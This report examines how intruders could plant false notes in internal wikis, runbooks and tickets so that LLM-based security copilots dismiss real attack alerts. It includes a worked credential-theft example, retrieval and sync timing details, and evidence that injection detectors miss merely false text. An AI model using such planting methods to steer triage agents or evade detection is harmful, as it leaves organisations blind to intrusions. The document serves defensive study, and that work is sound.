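# False notes planted by intruders in the internal wikis, runbooks and tickets that security copilots read

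## How can a false wiki note change what a security copilot decides?

A security copilot is an assistant or agent, built on a large language model, that helps staff investigate security alerts or decides on the alerts itself. To judge an alert, it needs information about what is normal in its organisation. Much of that information is in internal wiki pages, written procedures, tickets and the reasons staff give when they close a case. Employees edit these documents all the time, and an intruder who has taken over an employee's account can edit them too. A *planted note* is a false statement that someone puts into such a document so that a later reader misjudges an alert. For example, an intruder might write that a certain server sets off a certain alarm every night for a harmless reason. A copilot that relies on this note may close the alert for a real attack.

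### Alerts, and the notes that explain them

The work takes place in a security operations centre, the in-house or outsourced unit that monitors an organisation's computers and responds to attacks. Detection software checks telemetry (machine-recorded evidence such as logs, process records and network flows) against rules and raises an alert at each match. Most matches are harmless. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted 115 million network alerts over four years at one American supercomputing centre, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were related to successful attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had an ordinary business explanation. This was a research site with an unusually open network and nine security staff, so the exact shares may differ at a bank or a ministry.

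Alert triage means deciding whether an alert is a real attack to escalate or a false alarm to close. In most centres, junior analysts do this first, according to Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) in *‘Give Me Structure’*. A needless escalation wastes a senior colleague's time, but a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. A wrongful closure (a real attack closed as harmless) can therefore leave the attacker free to continue.

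An analyst often cannot recognise a benign trigger from the alert alone. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed analysts at a European centre a case with 15 alerts for port scanning and 2,034 logged events in four hours. The source was the company's own vulnerability scanner, as the asset database correctly recorded, but the activity looks like an attacker mapping the network. The researchers rated the case as trivial for someone who has that context and worth attention for someone who lacks it, so the interpretation depends on one inventory entry.

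Centres therefore write such context down. A runbook, which many security teams call a playbook, is a written procedure for handling a given kind of alert or fault. Ticket histories are a less formal record, where an analyst can look up how colleagues closed the same alert last month. Both kinds of record are untidy, and Kersten and colleagues note that playbooks have known problems with updates and maintenance, and that analysts rely heavily on knowledge nobody has written down.

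Known false alarms are especially worth recording. They tend to come from a minority of rules, as *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found at one centre, so a short note about one of those rules can save a lot of work. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) compare the options for maintaining a noisy rule. Maintainers rarely have the authority to remove the harmless program that triggers it, rewriting the rule takes a lot of work, and deleting it gives up the coverage. Adding an exception for that program is easier. In nine years of edits to a large public rule collection, they counted 1,642 occasions on which maintainers added exceptions and 304 on which they removed them, and they estimate that 86.7% of exceptions remain after three years.

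Those are exceptions inside detection rules, which stop the alert from firing. A wiki note takes effect after the alert fires, by giving the copilot a reason to dismiss it. The rule figures don't show how long wiki notes last, but the incentives look much the same. Someone has a reason to add the line on a night with many alerts, and nobody is responsible for removing it. A planted note would then sit among many old, unexplained notes, most of them true.

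### From wiki page to verdict

A language model has not learned an organisation's private pages in training, so other software has to put the text in front of it. Retrieval means finding documents related to a question and adding them to the text the model reads. In the common arrangement it runs like this:

1. A connector, software that copies or queries a source such as Confluence or ServiceNow, fetches the pages.
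2. The software cuts each page into passages. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, used passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 50.
3. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, 384 of them in one of their set-ups, such that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. An index stores the lists.
4. When an alert comes in, the software builds a query from details such as the machine's name and the rule that fired, converts the query in the same way and picks the closest passages, five in their main test.
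5. The software pastes those passages into the prompt beside the alert and whatever telemetry it has collected, and the model writes a verdict.

Closeness in step 4 measures similarity of subject, so a false passage about this exact server and alert scores as well as a true one, and probably better than a true but general page on credential theft. Splitting pages into passages can make things worse, because a passage may reach the model without its author or the date of its last edit unless the system is designed to keep them.

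When a copilot searches an index, it reads copies of wiki pages, so an edit or correction has no effect until the connector next copies the page. When it queries the wiki or ticket system live during an investigation, an edit takes effect immediately. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists these cases separately, using *RAG Poisoning* for malicious content in indexed data and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* for content that an agent's tools fetch. Some systems also supply fixed context with every request, without a search. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the model received up to 25 related events with each alert, plus entries from identity tables, such as a person's role and usual hours and whether the device was in the inventory. A false entry in those tables would reach the model with every alert about that person or machine.

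Products combine these routes, and some leave part of the choice to the analyst. For example, Microsoft tells Security Copilot users to name the connected index in the prompt when they want it searched.

### One alert, with the note and without it

In an invented example, a company's payroll server raises an alert for credential theft at 2:10 a.m. A program has read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds the credentials of logged-on users. Attackers do this to steal passwords, but harmless programs do it too. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reproduce a real rule for detecting this behaviour, which has exceptions for Windows Task Manager and an antivirus product. So the alert is ambiguous, and local context will settle it.

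In this case the program belongs to an intruder. Some days earlier, the intruder used a stolen employee account to add a note to the server's wiki page saying that this host always alerts and is safe to ignore. The copilot searches for the server's name and the name of the alert, and the page ranks first because it matches both. The prompt then contains a process record showing an unfamiliar program reading LSASS, alongside a passage that gives a harmless reason for it. The model writes that this is a documented false alarm, and the case closes. The closure reason goes into the ticket history, where the next search may find it and it may appear to be a second, independent confirmation.

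If the copilot handles the same alert with the original wiki page, its search returns only the server's owner and purpose, which don't explain the alert. The copilot then checks the telemetry to see which account started the program and where that account had logged on from. The logon came from a workstation that nobody has ever used to administer the payroll server, so the copilot escalates the alert. An analyst isolates the machine and resets the passwords.

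That second run is the favourable case, because copilots also close real attacks without a planted note. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts to agents of five common designs, and every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. A sixth design, which they built to fix the faults they had found, missed 3.1%. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of web servers, so the rates are weak evidence about credential theft. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the model closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed it an attack. The damage a planted note does is therefore the difference between the closure rates with and without the note, and a test needs to report both rates to measure it.

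### Four conditions for harm

The example goes wrong only because four things hold at once. The attacker can write to an operational document. The copilot reads the altered passage. The model believes it. And the verdict takes effect without a further check. As a chain of probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

P(harm) = P(write) × P(read | write) × P(believe | read) × P(no check | believe)

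If any one factor is near zero, the whole product is near zero, which is good for defenders. A high figure for one factor, such as the share of false notes that models believe in a test, is therefore not an estimate of the risk.

According to MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, the adversary must first get the false content into the victim's database, perhaps through access to the network or by abusing the process that feeds the index. The copilot may still not retrieve it, because the page has to be within the connector's reach and the passage has to outrank others for one of a few places in the prompt. Once in the prompt, the note may or may not change the copilot's decision. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the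 verdicts of eight code-review models.

The last condition depends on what the organisation lets the copilot do. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of such agents in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) count ticketing actions among the privileged tools and call for independent gates that the model cannot bypass. A person who approves each closure is, in principle, one such gate. But Breitinger and colleagues warn of automation bias, the habit of checking an automated result less carefully than one's own work. If they are right, the note only has to lead the copilot to a verdict that the analyst will approve without careful checking. They did not study human examiners, so for their setting this is an assumption.

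### A false statement is not a command

Most research on hostile text in documents concerns indirect prompt injection, where the text contains instructions to the model, for instance to disregard its task or send data somewhere. *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists tickets, logs and runbooks among the documents that can carry such instructions. A planted note contains false information but no instructions. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish the two by who is affected, since false evidence can mislead any person or machine that reasons from it, whereas only the model will obey an instruction hidden in the evidence.

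Defences against embedded instructions mostly look for instructions, so they tend to miss text that is merely false. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a detector that caught 99.4% of attacks in its own test set, nearly all of them embedded instructions, but only two of 300 passages that were simply false. A keyword filter caught none of the false passages. The same model had caught 14.3% of them before training, so learning to detect instructions seems to have made it worse at detecting false statements. Giri and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their filter flagged every document with an injected instruction but none in which they had swapped one name or number for another. They tested only about 15 altered documents per run, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%.

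False notes are even harder to filter out of runbooks, because genuine runbooks are full of commands. One public detector in Rai's comparison flagged 69% of harmless texts, including ordinary how-to material. A command filter on a runbook library is therefore liable to block real procedures and let a false note through.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, argue that text is an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine, however it is worded. In one of their cases, a buyer in a refund dispute claims that the authorised refund is $1,074.99, but the platform's order record, which the user has named as the basis for the decision, lists $899.99. The buyer's claim gives no instruction, but it is still an attack by their definition. In tests of five models on tasks of this kind, a defence that detects and removes injected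 text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' definition only partly fits a planted note. In each of their cases, a visible record has more authority than the attacker's text, and an agent that consults that record can get the answer right. But for the question "is this alert normal on this server?", the server's own wiki page may well be the most authoritative record. They classify a false claim from the source with authority over the subject as misinformation, which ordinarily takes independent evidence to detect. For a copilot, that evidence would usually be telemetry. Bilal and colleagues take a compatible view from the operations side. They classify internal runbooks as "semi-trusted", meaning valuable but possibly outdated or poisoned, and list corrupted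 runbooks separately from prompt injection.

### Who could plant one

An outsider normally can't edit an internal wiki. Tickets are easier to tamper with where customers or suppliers can open them, but the attacker who fits the payroll example is already inside. One kind of inside attacker has a foothold, meaning access such as a stolen employee account, but still needs to reach more machines and steal more passwords, and each step may set off an alert. The attacker plants a note so that the alert from a later step will be dismissed. The note therefore has to be in place, and in the index if there is one, before anybody triages that alert.

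The other kind is an insider, an employee or contractor who edits such pages as part of the job. An insider doesn't need to break in, and the edit looks like routine work. The page history records it under the insider's own name, whereas an intruder's edit would appear under the name of the person whose password was compromised.

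## Which internal documents do security copilots read?

Security copilots read different documents depending on the product, and the documents differ in who can edit them. Almost any employee may be able to edit a company wiki, but usually only security staff can edit closure reasons or a copilot's settings. As of late 2026, products that read wiki pages mostly do so when an analyst asks a question, or when they investigate faults rather than attacks. Products that start judging alerts without being asked rely more on past cases and on notes that security staff enter for them. Dropzone AI's product is a partial exception, and a company that builds its own agents can connect them to nearly anything.

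### Office assistants and triage tools

General office assistants, such as Atlassian's Rovo and Microsoft 365 Copilot, answer employees' questions from company documents. Researchers have attacked both in tests, but neither is mainly for judging alerts. If an analyst asks an office assistant whether an alert is normal on some server, a false wiki note could mislead the analyst. But the assistant doesn't work through the alert queue, and no case closes on its answer alone. A triage tool receives alerts and returns a verdict such as "benign" or "suspicious", which may lead directly to the case being closed.

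Microsoft's Copilot Studio is a general kit for building agents, so a company could use it for either purpose. Builders can connect Confluence spaces (collections of wiki pages) and ServiceNow knowledge bases, but only whole ones. A security team that wants its agent to read the runbooks in a space must therefore include every other page there, including any that other departments edit. Copilot Studio works from copies of these pages, which Microsoft refreshes every four to six hours. When someone asks a question, it also checks with the original system whether that person may read the page. This protects confidential pages, but it doesn't check whether the text is true or who last changed it.

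### Copilots that read documents on request

Microsoft Security Copilot searches a company's documents only when the analyst names them. It can get them from an index in Azure AI Search, Microsoft's document search service. Microsoft allows one connected index at a time, either for a single user or for everyone in the workspace. The copilot shows the titles of the documents it used but doesn't link to them, so an analyst who wants to check the original page has to find it.

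The alternative is to upload files, at most 3 MB each and 20 MB in total. According to Microsoft's *Add a source by uploading a file (Preview)*, only the account that uploaded a file can use it, and the analyst has to mention "uploaded files" in the prompt. An uploaded file is a fixed copy, so if an intruder later edits the wiki page it came from, the copilot won't read the edit unless somebody uploads the page again.

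These limits make a planted note less likely to reach Security Copilot during routine triage, at least by these two routes. But analysts may well ask questions that would retrieve one. Microsoft suggests that they ask for their organization's own steps for investigating an incident with repeated failed sign-ins. It also suggests asking Security Copilot to judge a named user's actions against an uploaded policy and state its confidence. Someone who had already altered the procedure or the policy could influence the answer.

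Palo Alto Networks offers a more direct route from wiki to copilot, through a preview feature that is off by default. *Manage knowledge sources (preview)* describes a Knowledge Center in Cortex XSIAM (the company's security operations platform) that can hold procedures, policies, past case context and analysts' notes. A user with edit permission uploads a file, or gives the address of a Confluence page or Google Drive file, and chooses which agents may use it. If the user chooses all agents, agents created later get the source too. The agents' answers include short labels that identify the sources.

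The Case Investigation Agent, on the same platform, summarises a case when an analyst opens it and then works on the analyst's requests. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Playbooks* lists historical case data among the sources the agent can read, so an old case note could affect a new investigation even if nobody has connected a wiki page.

ServiceNow keeps runbooks and old incidents in the same system as new incidents. Its *Configure the Security incident resolution plan skill* explains how an administrator attaches knowledge-base articles to the function that drafts incident resolution plans. Each article gets a priority and a condition, such as that the incident is a phishing case affecting a VIP. The function is on by default. Challita (2025), a ServiceNow employee, writes that the plan also draws on similar past incidents.

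The ServiceNow agent mainly drafts and carries out steps, rather than deciding whether an alert is real. In the version for operational technology (industrial equipment), the user has to approve the plan before the agent executes it, according to ServiceNow's *Security incident resolution AI agent*. That agent also has no automatic trigger unless an administrator adds one. However, ServiceNow is moving towards more autonomy. In August 2026 it announced a "Tier 2 SOC AI Specialist" as part of an effort to automate triage and investigation.

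Splunk's *The Evolution of the SOC* (2026) announced an agent that imports a company's written procedures into response plans, which other agents can carry out. If the import is a one-time copy, later edits to the original document would not change the plan, but a false statement already in the document would become part of it.

### Tools that judge alerts themselves

Datadog has two agents with similar names, and only the one for operations, Bits Investigation, reads Confluence runbooks. It investigates faults in software services, such as a sudden rise in errors. Datadog's *Knowledge Sources* advises engineers to link to the relevant Confluence page in the monitor message, the text that accompanies the alarm. During an investigation, the agent reads the page and follows the documented steps where it can.

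Bits Investigation also reads a file called bits.md, in which a team describes its environment. Datadog's sample file has a section on known noise and false positives. One entry says that nightly batch jobs push up processor use between 2:00 and 2:30, and tells the agent to classify a matching signal as expected unless there is additional impact. A planted note could take the same form, and the agent would be instructed to act on it. Because Bits Investigation is an operations tool, the note would usually make it misjudge a fault rather than wrongly close a security alert. But some attacks first appear as faults, for example when an intruder uses a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency.

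Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst* describes an agent that investigates security alerts. Once a company enables the agent, it starts investigating alerts from all eligible rules above medium severity and marks each one as benign or suspicious. It can investigate alerts about Confluence and Jira using their audit records, which log activity rather than the text of pages or tickets. Its company-specific context comes from organisation-wide instructions in the product's settings, which apply to every investigation, and from situational entries there, which apply to particular circumstances.

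A situational entry can have an expiry date, after which the agent ignores it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that most exceptions in detection rules were still there years later, and expiry dates are a sensible answer to that problem. But the date is optional, and a busy analyst has little reason to fill it in. Setting up the product requires a special configuration permission, so a stolen sales department account would normally not be enough to add an entry.

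Elastic's older AI Assistant, a chat tool, could read almost anything. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* distinguishes private entries, which affect one user, from global ones, which affect everyone in the same workspace. Editing a global entry requires a separate privilege. Users can also mark an entry as required knowledge, which sends it to the assistant with every message. But an entry can also be an index that a connector fills from Slack, Jira, GitHub or email. Elastic's *Use AI Assistant's Knowledge Base to improve response quality* gives the example of a Slack channel about ongoing incidents, which lets an analyst ask whether a new alert belongs to one of them. Anyone who can post in that channel can add text for the assistant to read without the privilege for editing global entries.

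Elastic has deprecated this assistant in favour of Agent Builder, which doesn't use or migrate the old entries. Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant* confirms that Agent Builder has no Knowledge Base, although the old entries remain available to anyone who switches back. Companies create their own agents, skills and tools in Agent Builder, so what an agent reads depends on what the company has connected to it.

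Elastic also sells a ready-made triage workflow, described in its *Journey to AlertZero*. The workflow collects the alert, related alerts, how often they occur and how earlier ones were resolved, then classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive. It can automatically close false positives above a confidence threshold the customer sets. This option is off by default, and Elastic recommends enabling it for one rule at a time.

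Dropzone AI's selling point is local knowledge. *Context Knowledge Base* opens with a backup job that sets off the same alert at 2 a.m., something only one person on most teams remembers. The product reads past tickets and the security team's documentation to learn about approved tools, known exceptions and who owns which system. Analysts can correct a verdict or record what is normal, and the correction then applies to similar alerts. The agent checks this context before each verdict and shows where it came from. Of the triage products here, this one is probably closest to the payroll example, because it combines automatic verdicts with a search for recorded exceptions. How easily an intruder could reach the documentation depends on where the customer keeps it. Many security teams keep theirs in a restricted part of the wiki, but some don't.

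For Google's Triage and Investigation Agent, Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists log searches, threat intelligence, data on how common a file or address is, and the case's tags and priority, but no wikis or runbooks. By default, the agent starts five minutes after an alert so that late events can arrive, and it takes about a minute on average. According to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, its verdict and confidence score can then determine the next steps in an automated playbook.

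Google is adding internal records in a different way. In *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, Mitchell (2026) described a Third-Party Context agent that chooses which details about users and other entities to fetch from Workday and ServiceNow during an investigation. Mitchell reported in April that the agent was in preview, but CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026* (2026) listed it as "coming soon" to preview. Mitchell mentions details such as the time and place of a user's last login, but not old tickets.

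CrowdStrike's assistant, Charlotte AI, triages detections using playbooks that CrowdStrike supplies, so an edit to a customer's wiki can't change them. Analysts can add their own knowledge during an investigation. Customers can also build custom agents and give them "knowledge files", which could include a copied runbook. By default, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions.

The table lists the routes. Its third column is partly inference, because vendors document who may connect a source, but each company decides who may edit the pages in it.

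| Product | Local documents and notes | Who can normally write to them | What triggers reading | How soon an edit arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Copilot, connected index | Wikis, procedures and past records in one index | Editors of the indexed pages | Analyst names Azure AI Search in the prompt | When the company next updates the index |
| Microsoft Security Copilot, uploaded files | Policies, procedures, templates | The person who uploads the file | Analyst mentions uploaded files | Only with a new upload |
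| Microsoft Copilot Studio (general agent builder) | Confluence spaces, ServiceNow knowledge bases, SharePoint | Editors of those pages and articles | A user's question | Four to six hours for copies; at once through the live SharePoint connector |
| Palo Alto Networks Knowledge Center (preview) | Uploaded files, linked Confluence pages and Google Drive files | Users with edit permission; editors of the linked page | Use of an agent that has the source | Up to 24 hours with automatic sync |
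| ServiceNow resolution plan | Attached runbooks, similar past incidents | Knowledge-base authors; analysts who handle incidents | A request for a resolution plan | Not stated |
| Datadog Bits Investigation (operations) | Linked Confluence runbooks, bits.md, memories from feedback | Editors of the runbook; engineers | An investigation of an alarm with a linked runbook | Probably the next investigation |
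| Datadog Bits Security Analyst | Organisation-wide instructions, situational entries | Staff with access to the product's settings | Automatic, for eligible alerts | Not stated |
| Elastic AI Assistant (deprecated) | Knowledge Base entries, connected Slack, Jira and other sources | Holders of the global-entry privilege; anyone who can write in a connected source | A user's message | When the index updates |
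| Elastic alert analysis workflow | Earlier resolutions of alerts | Analysts who close alerts | Automatic, for rules the customer selects | Not stated |
| Dropzone AI | Past tickets, security documentation, analysts' corrections | Analysts; editors of the tickets and documents | Every investigation | Corrections apply to later alerts; documents not stated |
| Google Cloud triage agent | Case tags and priority; no wiki or runbook | Staff who handle cases | Automatic, five minutes after the alert by default | Not stated |
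| CrowdStrike custom agents | Knowledge files | The team that builds the agent | Conditions set by the team | Not stated |

### Write access and update delays

The table covers two separate permissions, one to connect a document to the copilot and one to edit that document. Vendors guard the first fairly well. In Palo Alto's Knowledge Center, for example, someone needs edit rights to add a Confluence page. But once the page is added and automatic sync is on, anyone who can edit the page can change what the copilot receives the next day. A company that wants to know its exposure therefore has to check the wiki permissions of every connected page as well as the copilot's own access list.

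Periodic syncing can delay both a false note's arrival in the copilot and its removal. If an intruder alters a linked page just after Palo Alto's daily sync, the copilot will judge alerts on the old text for almost a day. If staff delete the note a week later, the copy may stay in use until the next sync unless someone disables the source, which Palo Alto allows. Microsoft's Copilot Studio syncs more often, but users can't trigger a refresh by hand. Datadog's runbook feature appears to read the page live, so it should have no such delay.

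Some of the text that copilots read is written by other copilots. Datadog adds its agent's conclusions to existing alert notifications in Slack and Jira. ServiceNow generates closure notes and codes when an incident is closed, as Challita describes. If a company lets a second tool learn from those tickets, a wrong verdict could spread through the case history, as in the payroll example. It is unknown whether this happens often, but the connections exist in current products. Records of who edited what may help trace such an error if they cover both the copilot and the source system.

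### How Elastic's triage agents went from 60% to 92%

This kind of context can affect how often triage agents agree with analysts. In August 2026 Elastic reported that the verdicts of its own security team's triage agents matched the analysts' closure reasons 92% of the time, up from about 60% when the agents had only the current alert and the data indexes for investigation. Elastic had not changed the model. Before the improvement, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries, because checking a wrong paragraph took longer than doing the triage by hand.

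The newer system works in this order:

1. A workflow fetches the investigation guide for the detection rule that fired. Detection engineers write these guides, sometimes with a separate part for the AI.
2. It looks up the user in Workday, a personnel system, to see whether the person joined within the last 90 days, will leave within the next 90, or works in a higher-risk area such as the help desk.
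3. It collects the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the last 30 days, with their closure reasons, summaries and comments, plus the verdicts the AI had given.
4. An agent called the Pattern Finder compares the new alert with this history. Among other things, it reports what percentage of recent cases were harmless.
5. An investigation agent receives that report and the guide, queries telemetry and gives a verdict. It treats the guide's steps as its main instructions.
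6. A third agent writes the summary that analysts see in the case and in Slack.

If the cases before and after the change were similar, at least 32 in every 100 verdicts would have come out differently with the same model. Such a large effect is plausible, since the payroll and vulnerability-scanner examples show how little an alert may reveal without local knowledge. It also means the verdicts now depend heavily on text people have written. According to the Pattern Finder's prompt, the analyst's closure reason and summary "should be seen as the truth". This is a reasonable way to correct the AI's past mistakes, but it makes no allowance for a false closure note.

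In step 3, Elastic's workflow looks up past cases by the rule's identifier, not by similarity, so a false closure reason doesn't have to outrank other passages and could come up whenever that rule fires during the next 30 days. After that, the lookup no longer returns it unless someone has repeated it in a newer case. The investigation agent still queries telemetry, and its report has a field for whether the current alert contradicts the pattern, so a false history doesn't determine the verdict by itself.

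Elastic gives the Pattern Finder no tools, so it can't run queries or take actions, which limits the damage from an embedded instruction. Elastic argues that this ensures injected content can't override the agent's behaviour. That seems too strong, because a false comment can still affect the conclusions that the Pattern Finder passes to the investigation agent.

The 92% is also less informative about security than it looks, because it measures agreement with analysts. The agents now see how the same team closed earlier cases on the same rule, so some of the gain may come from predicting the analysts' habits, including their mistakes. Elastic later added a Slack button that accepts the AI's verdict, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. If an analyst clicks it without checking, the case still counts as agreement, and the Pattern Finder will later treat the closure record as true.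 The button came after the other changes, so it may not explain the rise, but it makes any later figure harder to trust.

A high agreement rate can also hide missed attacks when most alerts are false alarms. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 alerts harmless would be right 96% of the time and miss both real threats. Elastic doesn't break down the 92% agreement rate by real attacks and false alarms, or report the number of cases. If there were 1,000 cases with ten real attacks, 92% agreement would leave 80 disagreements, which could include all ten attacks.

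Elastic changed several things at once, including dividing the system into three agents, so the result doesn't show how much each source contributed. The 32-point gain is also not an estimate of how many verdicts an intruder could reverse, because nobody planted a false note. The added context was presumably mostly true, and true context tends to fit the telemetry, whereas a note that covers for an attack may conflict with it. An intruder would also need the right account, because the text in this system comes from detection engineers, the personnel system and security analysts, and an ordinary employee's login would not normally give access to any of it.

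## Have intruders reached wikis and ticket systems, and did they change anything?

Intruders have repeatedly reached the wikis, ticket systems and chat channels of large organisations, in several cases with accounts that could probably have edited what they read. Victims and governments describe intruders who searched, copied, created accounts and sometimes deleted whole systems, but none reports that an intruder altered a wiki page, runbook or ticket to mislead the people responding. Cloudflare investigated thoroughly enough that the lack of such a finding is some evidence that no such change was made there, but in most of the other cases nobody mentions having checked.

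### Cloudflare, November 2023

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes an intrusion at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. It began in October 2023, when an intruder compromised Okta, a supplier that manages logins for businesses, and obtained a large set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed one service token and three service accounts (logins for software) because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them.

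The intruder reached the wiki and the tickets with two of the four credentials, both of which Cloudflare had issued to outside software. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's self-hosted Atlassian server. It belonged to Moveworks, which sells an assistant that answers employees' IT questions, the kind of assistant that reads company documents. One of the accounts belonged to Smartsheet, a work-management application, and had administrative rights in Jira. A security copilot's connector needs a credential too, and if the company has granted it broad rights, a thief may be able to do more with it than the copilot does.

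The intruder started probing on 14 November, failed to log in to Okta and to Cloudflare's customer dashboard, and reached Jira and the Confluence wiki the next day. The intruder searched the wiki for terms including "remote access", "secret", "client-secret", "openconnect", "cloudflared" and "token". Openconnect is a program for remote connections, and cloudflared is Cloudflare's software for linking private systems to its network. The intruder opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages (about 0.1%) and 36 of 2,059,357 Jira tickets (about 0.002%). The tickets covered vulnerability management, replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor authentication, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

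On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and added it to several groups. The new account would have preserved the intruder's access if Cloudflare had shut off the Smartsheet account. After pausing for several days, the intruder installed Sliver, a remote-control tool, on the Atlassian server through a Jira plug-in. Over the next day the intruder viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left the company, so it treated them as stolen.

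An automated alert exposed the intrusion. The intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group at 15:58 on 23 November, and the security team received the alert two minutes later. Analysts began investigating at 16:12 and disabled the account at 16:35. They found and disabled the fake employee account at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity was the following morning, and Cloudflare then removed Sliver.

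By then the intruder had about eight days of access behind them, administrative rights in Jira and an account that could pass for a colleague's. They could have put false notes in tickets, and probably in some wiki pages too, although Cloudflare doesn't list the new account's wiki permissions. A false note could also have explained away the alert on 23 November, since companies do change the rights of service accounts for ordinary reasons. But nothing suggests that this intruder tried to plant one. Prince and colleagues believe a nation state was looking for lasting access to the company's global network, and the searches fit that aim.

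Cloudflare didn't mention any edits, which is fairly good evidence that there were none. Its logs were detailed enough to count individual page views, it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate independently, and it published what it said was everything the two had found. They would probably have noticed an edit made through the normal interface. Still, Cloudflare doesn't mention comparing page histories. Staff searched tickets for leaked secrets and deleted certain browser recordings from the wiki in case they contained login tokens, but both steps address what an intruder could steal. Cloudflare also reinstalled its Atlassian products, which removes malicious software but would leave a false sentence on a page if the company then restored the same page data.

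### Intruders who followed the response

Lapsus$ was an extortion group that attacked technology companies, telecoms firms and governments in 2021 and 2022. It stole logins or bought them, sometimes from employees. Microsoft (2022) found that the group then searched Confluence, SharePoint, Jira, Teams and Slack for passwords to accounts with more privileges. The group also exploited unpatched flaws in Jira, Confluence and GitLab servers to get privileged credentials, so the wiki server was sometimes a step towards control of the whole network.

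According to Microsoft, Lapsus$ used that control in some cloud environments to create its own administrator accounts, redirect all of the organisation's email to one of them and remove every other administrator. After copying data, it often deleted the victim's systems, which set off the crisis response, and then joined the victim's crisis calls and internal discussions to follow what the responders were doing.

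The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major incidents, later reviewed the group's attacks. It consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports on global extortion-focused Lapsus$ hacker group, provides list of recommendations*. Tech Newsday's *Ditch SMS-based MFA, urges board investigating Lapsus$ gang's successful attacks* reports that the attacks included stealing material from a games company's Confluence and Slack servers, and stealing and deleting 50 terabytes of data from a government agency outside the United States.

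With that much access, Lapsus$ could have rewritten almost any runbook, but it had little reason to. A planted note is useful to an intruder who wants an alert closed quietly. Lapsus$ announced its attacks on social media and deleted servers to get the responders' attention, and in Microsoft's assessment it didn't seem to cover its tracks.

Scattered Spider, a criminal group, benefits more from concealment. It often gets in by calling the IT help desk. Its members call first to learn how password resets work, then call again posing as an employee and ask for the password or the second login factor to be reset. *Scattered Spider* (2023) is a joint advisory by the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with Canadian, Australian and British agencies. Its latest update, from July 2025, draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025.

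Once inside, the group looks through SharePoint sites, documents that explain where credentials are stored, and instructions for remote access. It also searches Slack, Teams and email for conversations about its own intrusion and any security response. According to the FBI and CISA, members frequently join response calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them and find another way in. They sometimes join under new identities they have created inside the organisation, backed by fake social media profiles.

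This is the closest any of these cases comes to planting notes. The group already wants to know what responders believe, and it has accounts it could use to mislead them. The advisory describes members reading and listening, but not feeding responders false information. Posting false information would often require no further break-in, because an account that can read a Slack channel can usually post in it. A copilot connected to that channel, as Elastic's older assistant could be, would read the post too.

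### Stolen Jira logins and flawed servers

Other attackers have targeted ticket systems directly. In 2024 and 2025, members of HellCat, an extortion group, claimed a series of thefts from companies' Jira servers. Schneider Electric confirmed unauthorised access to an internal project-tracking platform, Telefónica to an internal ticketing system, and Ascom to its technical ticketing system. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, traced several of these thefts to infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer. An employee's Jira login normally lets the user comment on tickets and often edit them, so these intruders could probably have changed tickets. In their short statements, the companies discussed the access and stolen data but didn't mention changes to tickets.

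Intruders can also get in through a flaw in the server software, without an employee's login. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in self-hosted SharePoint servers that, according to CISA, gave them full access to the content and let them run code on the server. A year earlier, CISA had reported that attackers were exploiting two ServiceNow flaws that let them run code on the platform without logging in. Anyone who can run code on the server that stores the documents can generally alter them, possibly without leaving the usual entry in the page history. In the SharePoint attacks, investigators mostly reported stolen cryptographic keys and, in some cases, ransomware.

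The most recent large flaw, in Atlassian's software, gives less access than those two. On 5 October 2026 Atlassian disclosed that anyone who could reach an unpatched server could read certain files on it without logging in. The flaw affected eight of its self-hosted Data Center products, including Confluence and Jira. The Hacker News' *Critical Atlassian Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Read Known Files Across 8 Products* (2026) explains that the attacker must already know a file's exact name and location, and that the exposed folder holds the web application itself. Wiki pages and tickets are normally stored in a database outside that folder, so the flaw alone doesn't let anyone edit a page and ordinarily wouldn't let anyone read one.

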